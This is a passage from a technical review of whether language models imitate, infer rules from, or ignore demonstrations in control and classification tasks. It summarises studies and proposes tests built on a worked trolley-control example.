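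Brooks, Walls and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, a paper from the 2023 NeurIPS conference, compared a method based on prediction with two kinds of copying. Policy iteration estimates how well each action would turn out under the current policy, picks the best one, and repeats this with the improved policy. They used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to make the estimates. For each possible action, Codex simulated the rest of the episode by predicting the next state, the reward, whether the episode would end, and the next action. It based these predictions on records of earlier play in the prompt. The surrounding program then added up the predicted rewards,

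Q(o, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where o is the current observation, a is the action under consideration, r₁, r₂ and so on are the predicted rewards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program chose the action with the highest Q.

In their simplest game, the player moves along a row of positions numbered 0 to 7 and earns a reward of 1 for choosing "try goal" at position 4. Suppose the player is at position 2, γ is 0.8, and the simulated player heads straight for the goal after the first move. Moving right leads to the reward on the third step, so Q is 0.8², or 0.64. Moving left delays the reward until the fifth step, so Q is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The program therefore moves right, even if no episode in the prompt has reached the goal from position 2.

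One comparison replaced Codex's predictions with a lookup table, which searched the record for the same state and action and stopped if there was no match. Another had Codex imitate successful episodes directly. Only the full method learned good policies in all six games, which Brooks and colleagues attribute to its ability to generalise to unseen states. The result is evidence against pure lookup, but weaker evidence against imitation, at least in their version of Space Invaders. The imitation method had only one or two successful episodes by the end of that game's training, and it was set to act randomly until it had three, so it apparently never imitated any.

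Codex mainly had to infer how each game responds to actions, not an expert's policy. The surrounding program did the arithmetic and chose the moves. The prompts also gave hints, such as whether the player was at the goal, and used descriptive names like "paddle.left()", so prior knowledge may have helped.

### What the reward adds

All these systems except the walking robot received rewards for their own attempts, so they are weaker evidence about learning from demonstrations. Such feedback can help a model tell rules apart when the demonstrations can't. Similarly, the log of an old shower can't settle whether to follow "turn left" or "make it hotter" in the bathroom where the tap turns the other way, but a bather who tries the tap will find out within seconds.

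Feedback can also help a model produce a solution it learned in training. In *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a language model's first program for standard CartPole scored 9.9 out of 500. A system called LangProp then had the model rewrite the program repeatedly to increase the reward, and nine of ten runs reached an optimal controller within ten updates. One solution was a PID controller, a textbook design that reacts to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The model had no expert demonstrations from which to infer a rule. Its training data probably described PID controllers, and the scores guided its rewrites towards one.

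Success after 100 scored attempts therefore doesn't tell us how well the same model would do with demonstrations alone.

### Predicting an agent from its record

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, tested language models without letting them learn by trial and error. They recorded agents trained by reinforcement learning and asked whether language models could understand an agent from its record. The tests used about 2,000 recorded steps from seven tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot, Pendulum, landing a spacecraft, and lifting, pushing and sliding an object with a robot arm.

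The models answered five questions:

- What will the agent do next?
- Which action took it from one given state to the next?
- Is this proposed action right?
- How will the state change after a given action?
- What was the state before that action?

For changes of state, a model only had to predict whether each measurement would rise, fall or stay the same. The prompt described the task and mentioned that the agent was optimally trained.

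Average accuracy (%) with numbered steps in the record, from Lu and colleagues:

| Task and question | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, next action | 81.5 | 68.6 | 87.1 |
| Mountain Car, next state | 37.4 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| Acrobot, next action | 46.4 | 45.0 | 64.7 |
| Acrobot, next state | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pendulum, next action | 17.5 | 3.5 | 12.4 |
| Pendulum, next state | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

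Random guessing would get 33% of the next actions right in Mountain Car and Acrobot, and 10% in Pendulum, where the models chose among ten ranges of force. The Mountain Car scores look good compared with guessing, but repeating the agent's last action would probably score well too, because the car has to push in one direction for many steps to gain speed. Lu and colleagues don't report that baseline.

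The state scores are low partly because a prediction apparently counted only if every measurement was right, and Acrobot has six. But if all six changed, guessing "rise" or "fall" at random for each would be right 1.6% of the time, which is better than any model in the table. The answer format also lowered the models' scores in Pendulum, where GPT-3.5 reached 57% at best when it gave the force as a number, compared with 39% when it had to name the range.

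A model that infers the agent's policy should do better with a longer record of the agent's behaviour. Accuracy rose with the first few steps of history but then levelled off or fell. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, did best overall with only one or two past steps, and Llama 3 70B did best on Acrobot with none. When the researchers removed the task description and kept the numbers, accuracy fell on most measures. The models seem to have relied more on what they knew about the task than on what this particular agent had done.

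The end of a Mountain Car episode is an especially clear case. The agent keeps accelerating to the right until it crosses the finish line. Even with a longer history, GPT-3.5 predicted that it would brake or turn back to avoid overshooting, which doesn't matter in the game. Either repeating the last action or working out the agent's rule would have produced the right predictions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a bias from training towards cautious actions overrode the evidence.

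None of this proves that language models can't infer a policy. A few steps from one episode often don't contain enough information to identify the policy, and an agent that sometimes acts oddly is hard for anyone to predict. The four models also date from 2024 or earlier. The text-game studies of 2026 test newer models more fairly, because they use rules that the experimenters know and demonstrations meant to reveal those rules.

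## The view that examples call up knowledge the model already has

GPT-3.5 predicted that the Mountain Car agent would brake whatever the record showed, so its training seems to have outweighed the examples. Some researchers think that even when a model answers correctly, its skill comes mostly from training. On this view, the model uses a demonstration mainly to identify the task and the form of the answers.

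The view comes from research on classification, in which a model reads a text and gives it a label such as "positive" or "negative". Classification suits the question because researchers can easily put wrong labels in the examples and check whether the model's accuracy falls.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 labelled examples and then a new text to label. In one version all the labels were correct, and in another the researchers drew each label at random from the possible ones, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions (only six for the two largest models).

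Random labels in the examples lowered scores by at most 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models usually still did much better than they did without examples. A model trained specifically to learn from examples lost the least, at under one point.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Models given texts without labels, or labels without texts, did about as badly as models given no examples, or worse. The models were evidently using the kind of text, the set of possible labels and the layout of the prompt.

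Min and colleagues conclude that a model may ignore the link between texts and labels in its examples and rely on its training instead. They cite Reynolds and McDonell, who argued in 2021 that demonstrations help the model find a task it can already do, which they called "task location". If so, examples may not help with a task that training hasn't covered.

But a model that infers rules should ignore random labels too. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right. Suppose a learner is choosing between the usual meaning of the labels and the reverse, and expects whichever rule is true to hold in 90% of examples. If c of n labels are right, the evidence favours the usual meaning by a factor of

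(0.9 / 0.1)^(c − (n − c)) = 9^(2c − n).

With 8 of 16 labels right, the factor is 1, so the learner keeps its prior belief. With all 16 wrong, the evidence favours the reverse by 9¹⁶ (nearly two quadrillion) to one, which should overturn almost any prior belief. Labels that are always wrong are therefore a fairer test than random ones.

Min and colleagues tried this as well, on smaller models. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. This is better evidence for their view, at least for models of that size.

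### Recognising a task and learning one

A year later, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that normally work together. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the example texts and labels, without using which label belongs to which text, and then applies what it knows from training. In symbols,

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}),

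where x is the new text, y is its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the example texts and their labels. The right-hand side contains the same texts and labels as the left, but no longer in pairs. In task learning, the model picks up a new link between texts and labels from the pairs.

Examples with random labels can help the model only through recognition. To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers. They randomly reassigned the numbers for every prompt, because models tend to associate "0" with "negative".

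They tested three model families on 16 datasets. With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as models grew and examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they got, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their scores with ordinary labels.

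So large models can learn something from the pairs, but it may not be much. A model that can already distinguish praise from criticism only has to learn which number stands for praise. With two labels there are only two possible assignments, so one correct example could be enough to show which is right. Identifying a control rule usually takes far more evidence. Scores with arbitrary numbers also rose less with model size on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the examples to a pattern from training.

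Later studies of the networks themselves support the distinction between task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced the two abilities to largely different parts of the network. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during training.

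### Flipped labels

Some models can also follow examples that contradict their training, which task recognition doesn't explain. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, while one that learns the reversed rule falls well below 50%.

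The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over six tasks with 16 examples per label, so it must have got the reversed rule from the examples. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but the GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain this ability as they get larger. But OpenAI hasn't published the size of text-davinci-002, so differences in training could also explain why it could follow the reversed rule and GPT-3 couldn't.

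Training affects whether a model follows flipped labels. Versions of PaLM with extra training in following instructions never scored below chance when the labels were flipped, as they would have if they had consistently followed the flipped labels. They were, however, better than the original models at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability to follow flipped labels, even when that training contains none.

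Recent repeats give a mixed picture. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tasks with two labels:

| Task (accuracy, %) | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
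| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

Krishna Kumar argues that models of this size can't override what labels mean, and cites an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model. Accuracy is more informative, and on sentiment the model followed the flipped examples about half the time. Its accuracy fell by only 5 to 10 points after one flipped example but by more than 40 after eight, so further examples might have pushed it below chance.

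Other studies suggest that models can learn flipped labels from examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including one with only 1.2 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on one group of tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotions, reports that performance with flipped and meaningless labels was poor at first but caught up with performance with the original labels in one setting. In another setting, performance with meaningless labels never caught up.

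The last row of the table supports Min and colleagues, though. Flipped examples raised accuracy on duplicate questions by 31 points, presumably because they still showed what the task was. Examples also strongly affect the form of the answer. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that models with up to eight billion parameters gave 42% to 67% of their probability to the nonsense words used as labels in the examples. This happened even when the examples used five different words, so that there was no single word to copy.

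*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) compares examples with written definitions. Political scientists sort texts with a codebook, which lists and defines categories. The researchers attached each codebook definition to a different category name and gave the model no examples. Depending on the dataset, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 3% to 13% of texts and the original scheme for 21% to 56%.

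The researchers then added examples similar to each test text. Mistral scored between 0.021 and 0.025 on the new scheme, where 1 is perfect, when the examples kept their old labels, and between 0.485 and 0.704 when the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions. Llama-3.3-70B also improved. These gains would be very unlikely if the examples only called up a task the models already knew.

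The result doesn't show that the models inferred a rule, since copying the label of a similar text would work too. On two of the three datasets, taking the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model, gave 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral got from those examples. Randomly chosen examples lowered scores in all 12 comparisons, although they should convey the task and the answer format about as well as similar ones. This fits copying better than it fits the idea of task location. But even Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the models of late 2026, which may weigh examples differently.

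### Controllers written from memory

In control, this view would explain why recent models can operate robots well without a demonstration and gain little from one, and why scores often stay flat with more demonstrations. It also predicts that a model can produce a familiar controller without being shown one.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, give an early case. They asked Codex for a function to balance the pole in CartPole, without an example of a controller. Codex wrote a program that calculates

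u = θ + θ̇,

where θ is the pole's angle from vertical and θ̇ is how fast the angle is changing, with rightward values positive. The program pushes the cart left if u is negative and right otherwise. Suppose the pole leans right by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) but is swinging back at 0.2 radians per second. Then u is −0.15, and the cart moves left to slow the swing. This is proportional-derivative (PD) control, which is PID control without the term for accumulated error.

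Liang and colleagues attribute the program to "the knowledge already stored in the language model". But their prompt hinted at much of the answer. The function name ended in "with_pd_control", and a comment explained that 1 meant right and 0 meant left. They note that without such hints the code could look reasonable but fail, for instance by outputting a continuous force instead of a direction. The controller also worked only if the pole started nearly upright, and they report no score for it.

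*LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024) prints the first CartPole program from its experiments, which GPT-3.5 wrote and which scored 9.9 out of 500. When the pole leans more than 0.1 radians, the program sensibly pushes the cart towards that side. At smaller angles it outputs 0, which a comment in the code describes as taking no action. But the prompt had defined 0 as a push to the left, so the cart immediately moves left and the pole tips over.

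The model had a roughly correct idea of how to balance a pole but used the wrong code for an action. Fixing that mistake probably wouldn't have been enough, since a similar rule from Qwen2.5 kept the pole up for only about 50 steps. After feedback, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that earned a perfect score. Ishida and colleagues call it a PID controller, but the printed version uses PD control for both the pole and the cart. Codex had produced the same basic design immediately when the function's name specified it.

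In both cases, the model seems to have had more knowledge of pole balancing than of the interface. A demonstration could fill that gap by showing which number stands for a push in each direction. That would greatly improve the score without teaching the model anything about control.

### Why textbook tasks are poor tests

Solutions to CartPole are widely available online. If a model balances the pole after reading demonstrations, it may have inferred the expert's rule, or it may have already memorized a controller. A low score without demonstrations doesn't rule out memorization, as GPT-3.5's mix-up over the action code shows. To tell whether a model has learned a rule from demonstrations, researchers need a task whose solution the model can't already know.

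Models can remember specific details of standard tasks. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write programs to steer a ball through a maze that comes with a popular software package. The model reproduced the map from the package's documentation without internet access, so the researchers had to design a new maze.

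### PromptPO and an unfamiliar world

The maze was one of 19 tasks on which Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared reinforcement learning with their own method, PromptPO. PromptPO uses no demonstrations. It looks for a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the average total reward over an episode,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where π is the policy, r₁ is the reward on the first step and T is the number of steps.

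The model receives Python descriptions of the observations, the actions and the reward, but not of how the environment responds to actions. It writes code to summarise each episode, then writes ten candidate policies as code. The software runs all ten and reports the one with the highest return. The model comments on that policy in a few sentences and writes ten new candidates. Its prompt still includes the best policies from earlier rounds.

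PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning method on 15 tasks, and on 11 it needed less than a tenth of the practice. It did well at simulated insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and motorway traffic, where general knowledge should help. It also learned four robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, with much less practice than reinforcement learning.

All four losses were in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the actions are the forces on each joint. Three of the tasks were making simulated bodies run or hop, and the fourth was balancing a two-jointed pole on a cart. In MuJoCo, PromptPO did comparably well only at reaching with a two-jointed arm and at swimming, where it needed far more practice than reinforcement learning. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that language models struggle with such fine control. In the robot-arm tasks, by contrast, the model only had to specify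 where the hand should move.

The losses also fit the idea that the model relies on designs it knows. In all the robotics tasks, it wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further something is from its target, and then adjusted their settings. This approach is sensible for moving a hand to a door handle, but it may be too simple for running.

For the remaining five tasks, the researchers invented NoiseWorld, a set of randomly generated boards that can't have been in the model's training data. The player has 100 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid from one corner to the opposite corner. The player loses 1 point per step and gains 1,000 for reaching the goal. Numbers mark the different kinds of square. Some squares are walls, some tend to hold the player in place, some tend to send the player back to the start, and some end the game with a 1,000-point penalty. The prompt doesn't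 define the numbers.

PromptPO did as well as reinforcement learning on every board and came close to the best possible result on three. The model wrote programs that estimated from experience how often each move worked and then calculated the best route. For example, if moves out of a sticky square succeed one time in four, leaving it takes four steps on average instead of one, so a detour that adds only two steps is better.

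A simple version of the prior-knowledge view, that the model recognises a task and recalls its solution, can't explain NoiseWorld because there was no solution to recall. But the programs used standard textbook planning methods, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that the model used general knowledge of how to solve such problems. The model also learned less from NoiseWorld than the scores imply, because its programs did the estimating and its best policies came in the first round, before it had received any feedback.

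This view is hard to distinguish from rule inference if prior knowledge includes general methods for finding solutions, because a model that learned in training how to work out rules from evidence uses that knowledge whenever it infers a rule. It is useful to ask how specific the knowledge is, and whether the model would act differently if the demonstrations followed another rule.

The other two NoiseWorld boards had a hidden rule of this kind. The goal gave a reward only if the player had first visited two special squares in the right order. Neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning discovered the rule, but once the researchers explained it in words, the model wrote a policy that followed it. A recording of an expert visiting both squares would also have hinted at the rule. PromptPO doesn't use demonstrations, so the study didn't test whether the model would have worked out the rule from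 one.

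## Tests that tell the three apart

An experimenter can tell copying, rule inference and prior knowledge apart only in situations where they lead to different actions. A made-up control task with one motor and two measurements shows how to find such situations.

### A trolley on a track

A trolley with a mass of 1 runs along a straight track without friction, and the aim is to bring it to rest at position 0. Its state consists of its position x and its velocity v, both positive to the right. The expert's policy is

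u = −2x − 3v,

where u is the push from the motor, also positive to the right. The −2x pushes the trolley back towards 0, and the −3v acts as a brake. Real controllers often have this form, a weighted sum of measurements. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Linear Quadratic Regulator for Robotic Control Tasks*, build one into a robot controller because software can work out the weights in advance, which leaves little to compute at each step.

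The prompt contains three recorded steps:

| Position x | Velocity v | Expert's push u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 |

The model then has to act at (−1, 0), where the trolley is at rest to the left of the target. A model that inferred the rule pushes with +2. A model that copies the nearest example, (1, 0), pushes with −2 and sends the trolley further from the target. A model that ignores the recording and uses a remembered controller, say u = −x − 2v, pushes with +1.

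All three answers differ, but the gap between +1 and +2 is weak evidence. Both controllers bring the trolley to rest at 0, so their success rates would be the same. The gap also exists only because the remembered controller happens to have different weights from the expert's, and an experimenter can't look up the remembered weights. The direction of the push is more reliable, but it only distinguishes the copier from the other two.

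Now suppose someone reverses the motor's wiring, so that a positive command pushes the trolley left. The expert compensates, and the demonstrations show u = 2x + 3v, with commands of 2, 4 and 5. At (−1, 0) the answers become:

| How the model chooses | Normal motor | Reversed motor |
|---|---|---|
| Rule inference | +2 | −2 |
| Copying the nearest example | −2 | +2 |
| Remembered controller | +1 | +1 |

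The signs of a model's answers for the two motors are enough to tell the three apart. The rule learner switches from plus to minus, the copier switches from minus to plus, and the model with the remembered controller answers with a plus both times because it doesn't react to the change. A model that answers with a minus both times fits none of the three and may just favour that answer.

The sizes are still worth recording because a model could pass a test that scored only direction without inferring the expert's weights. It could learn from the demonstrations which way the motor pushes and take everything else from memory, in which case it would answer +1 and then −1.

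The test state also matters, because the expert's rule and the remembered controller agree wherever x = −v. At (−1, 1), for example, both give −1 with the normal motor, so testing only there would not show which one the model used.

### What the demonstrations have to contain

Without the third demonstration, no learner could work out the velocity term from the recording. For a rule of the form u = ax + bv, the step at (1, 0) gives a = −2, and the step at (2, 0) gives 2a = −4, which adds nothing new. Only the step at (1, 1) determines b, because it gives a + b = −5 and so b = −3. A hundred more recordings of a stationary trolley wouldn't determine b. The missing term matters because with b = 0 the trolley swings back and forth around the target forever. A model could still guess from prior knowledge that the trolley needs a brake.

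Whether the demonstrations identify a rule depends on which other rules are candidates. If the candidates include rules with a constant push, u = ax + bv + c, then (2, 0) is no longer redundant and the learner needs all three steps. If they also include u = −2|x| − 3v, which ignores the side of the target the trolley is on, three steps aren't enough. That rule fits every demonstration and gives −2 at (−1, 0), as copying does, so a push of −2 there doesn't prove that a model copies.

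*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) points out that data never fully determine how a learner should generalize, so the choice depends on its inductive biases, which are its preferences among the possible answers. An experimenter can still rule out the obvious rivals. Adding the step (−5, 0) → +10 excludes the rule with |x|, and it doesn't help a nearest-example copier, because (1, 0) is still closer to the test state. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) build such a check into their text game, *HERO'S JOURNEY*, whose demonstrations always contain enough information to recover the hidden rule.

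### Eight tests

The same reasoning leads to tests for real tasks. The predictions below are for a model that uses only one of the three methods.

| Test | Copying | Rule inference | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay control: repeat the demonstrated episode | Succeeds | Succeeds if the rule is identifiable | Same as without demonstrations |
| Zero-shot baseline: remove the demonstrations | Falls to chance | Falls to chance | No change |
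| Unseen states | Gets worse further from the examples | Holds up if the rule is identifiable | Same as without demonstrations |
| Changed dynamics | Repeats the old actions | Applies the old rule, or adapts it to the expert's goal | Depends on what it knows of the new system |
| Renamed or reversed actions | Right near the examples | Right everywhere | Keeps the usual meaning |
| Demonstrations from another task | Imitates the wrong task | Keeps what the tasks share | Little change |
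| Varied coverage | Improves as examples get closer | Improves until the rule is identifiable | Flat |
| Comparison with a program that only copies | Similar score and errors | Better where no example has the right action | No particular relation |

The replay control, which Ruoss and colleagues included in their benchmark, is mainly useful when a model fails it. If a model can't repeat an episode that is in its prompt, its failure in a new episode is weak evidence about rule inference, since it may not be able to read the recording. Passing the control only shows that the model can use the format. In a task with random events, such as a trolley that sometimes slips, a model that copies the recorded actions exactly can still fail the control.

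The zero-shot baseline shows how much the demonstrations help, but not why. They may only tell the model which commands exist and how large the numbers usually are. A fairer baseline gives that information in words. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) used one to test how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 predict numbers such as the price of a used car. Its prompt without examples stated the average and the typical spread. The paper compared this baseline with three prompts that contained examples. The first named the features (mileage, fuel economy), the second called them only "Feature 1" and so on, and the third kept the names but used random prices.

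Unnamed examples beat the prompt without examples, and named examples did better still. Examples with random prices gave the worst results, which worsened as more were added. The models therefore used both the examples and what they knew about cars, and Nafar and colleagues describe in-context learning as a spectrum between learning from examples and recalling knowledge. But none of their prompts distinguishes learning how price depends on mileage from copying the price of a similar car.

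### Reversed actions and swapped tasks

Reversing the actions in a control task is like flipping the labels in a classification task. The test needs a state that is missing from the demonstrations, because at a demonstrated state such as (1, 0), the copier and the rule learner both respond correctly to the reversed motor, and only the remembered controller fails. Renaming the commands with nonsense words is a milder test, since it removes a cue learned in training without contradicting it. A model that fails with reversed actions may have inferred the rule but not followed it, because motors usually push in the commanded direction.

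Giving a model demonstrations from another task tests whether it depends on the demonstration at all. Such demonstrations are poor evidence of copying if they leave out a command that the test requires, as the ALFWorld experiments illustrate. Another test keeps the starting scene fixed and uses several demonstrations, each pursuing a different goal. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a simulated robot arm. The predictor was a network trained to fill in tables of numbers, rather than a language model. It was trained without robot data, and its weights stayed fixed. It achieved the demonstrated goal in 75.6% of attempts, so the demonstration clearly steered it. Copying could explain this result, but prior knowledge alone could not. A method that only retrieved actions from the demonstration reached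 48% on the same group of tasks.

### Varying what the demonstrations cover

New demonstrations usually add both information about the rule and examples close to the test. These effects can be separated in the trolley example by adding the step (0, 0) → 0. A learner of linear rules gains no information from this step, so its answer at (−1, 0) stays at +2. But the copier's answer changes from −2 to 0, because the new step is now the nearest example.

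Removing (1, 1) has the opposite effect. Suppose the test state is (1, −2), where the trolley is moving quickly to the left. With all three demonstrations, the rule learner answers +4 and the copier answers −2, the value from the nearest example. Without (1, 1), the copier still answers −2, but the rule learner can no longer infer the velocity term.

The same separation should be possible with robots. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) measured how much each demonstration helped a trained robot policy that takes demonstrations as input without updating its weights. On one task, the demonstration that a similarity measure ranked first was the second least helpful of twenty. The paper concludes that similarity identifies the right task, but not the most useful demonstration of it.

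A score that levels off once the demonstrations are enough to identify the rule is good but not conclusive evidence of rule inference. The score of a model that copies also levels off once it has an example near every test state. A flat score may mean that the model relies on prior knowledge or can't use the demonstrations at all.

### Unseen states and copiers that interpolate

A state absent from the demonstrations is a hard test for a copier only if the nearby examples suggest the wrong action. At (1.5, 0), a copier that averages the two nearest examples gets (−2 − 4)/2 = −3, the same as the rule gives. Within the range of the examples, a copier that interpolates well is hard to tell from a rule learner. The two are easy to tell apart at (−1, 0), because the correct action is +2 and any weighted average of −2, −4 and −5 is negative. In a good test state, therefore, the correct action lies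 outside the range of the demonstrated actions.

Another solution is to make the unseen case equally similar to examples with different answers. Dasgupta and colleagues adapted such a test from psychology. A learner sees a green diamond called "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both called "fep". The learner then has to name a green circle. A learner who notices that colour decides the name says "dax". One who compares the whole object with the examples has no reason to prefer either name, since the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

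In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave this test to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Small transformers trained on artificial data followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but compared whole objects when the examples were in the prompt. Training them on sequences that required a rule made them follow one from the prompt too. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule from the prompt, while one with a billion hardly did. So the tendency to copy from a prompt depends on a model's size and training.

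The most direct check is to write a program that only copies and run it on the same test. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, did this for LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations. At each decision, their program finds the stored moments most like the present one and averages the actions that followed, giving closer matches more weight:

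action = Σ αᵢaᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(−dᵢ/τ),

where aᵢ is the action sequence from stored moment i, dᵢ is that moment's distance from the present one, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Without any policy training, the program succeeded in 91.7% of attempts. It reached 82.4% on altered versions of the tasks, a smaller drop than any of the nine trained policies in the comparison had. High scores on LIBERO, even on altered scenes, therefore don't require much more than copying.

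Grachev and colleagues also measured how closely the trained policies' actions matched those of a simpler version of the copying program. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the eight policies they measured scored between 0.63 and 0.93. Good controllers often agree however they work, so these scores should be compared with that of the expert, whose actions in demonstrations left out of the store scored 0.78. Five of the eight policies matched the program more closely than the expert did, which is better evidence of copying than the raw scores.

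A copying score depends heavily on how well the program copies. Replaying only the single best match reduced success to 78.6%, and comparing raw pixels instead of learned image features reduced it to 57.2%, so a language model that beats a crude copying program may only be better at copying. Xu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving nearest-neighbour retrieval the same features and demonstrations as their own predictor, and the predictor still did better on average. In text games with few options, the copying score can be the chance of succeeding by guessing among the items in the demonstrations, as in *HERO'S JOURNEY*.

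Copying and rule inference can be hard to tell apart even with a good score for comparison. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gave models five examples of a hidden rule on short lists of numbers, then asked for either the rule or the answer to a new case. On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time but gave the right answer 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%. Accuracy was higher when an example was close to the new case, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models reason from nearby examples rather than from rules.

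But in their own illustration, copying the neighbouring example's answer would be wrong. The rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], the neighbouring example is [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], and the new case is [3, 4, 7], so the right answer is [11, 11, 7]. To produce that answer, a model has to account for how the answer changes when the middle number goes up by one, which is part of the rule. The model may also be able to use a rule that it can't state.

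A system can be designed to do this. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict an action from the nearest examples, their actions and how far the present state is from each. On the trolley, such a network could start from the action −2 at (1, 0) and add 2 for each of the two units that the test state lies further left, which gives +2. The outcome is the same whether one calls this copying with corrections or a rule. An experiment can measure how far from the examples the model's answers stay correct.

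### Changed dynamics and the expert's goal

In a changed-dynamics test, the experimenter alters how the system responds to actions, for example by doubling the trolley's mass. The right action may then depend on the expert's goal, which the demonstrations may not reveal.

Suppose the expert wants either to move the trolley along a particular path back to 0, with an acceleration of −2x − 3v, or to keep the running total of 4x² + 5v² + u² as small as possible, which is a compromise between speed and effort. At a mass of 1, both goals lead to u = −2x − 3v. At a mass of 2, following the path requires u = −4x − 6v, while the best compromise is about u = −2x − 3.6v. With the heavier trolley at (−1, 0), an expert following the path would push with +4 and an expert making the compromise would push with +2, and we can't tell from the original recordings which is right.

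Inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour, has always had this difficulty. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes how many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, if every action earned the same reward, any behaviour would be optimal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) how much remains unknown about the rewards of agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. Knowing the full policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, that leaves 10 of the 40 rewards free.

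Their remedy is to observe the agent pursuing the same rewards in another environment. If the two environments differ enough, the rewards can be identified up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same idea, since each new environment can rule out rewards that fit the agent's behaviour in earlier ones. A fair test that changes the dynamics should therefore either include demonstrations on trolleys of different mass or state the goal in words.

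*Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) uses a design of this kind to test trained robot policies. Its demonstrations cover four tasks and six types of low-level controller, with four settings for each type. It compares policies given only a description of the new controller with policies also given a demonstration of an expert using it on another task. This separates the effect of information about how the system responds from the effect of an example of how an expert handles it.

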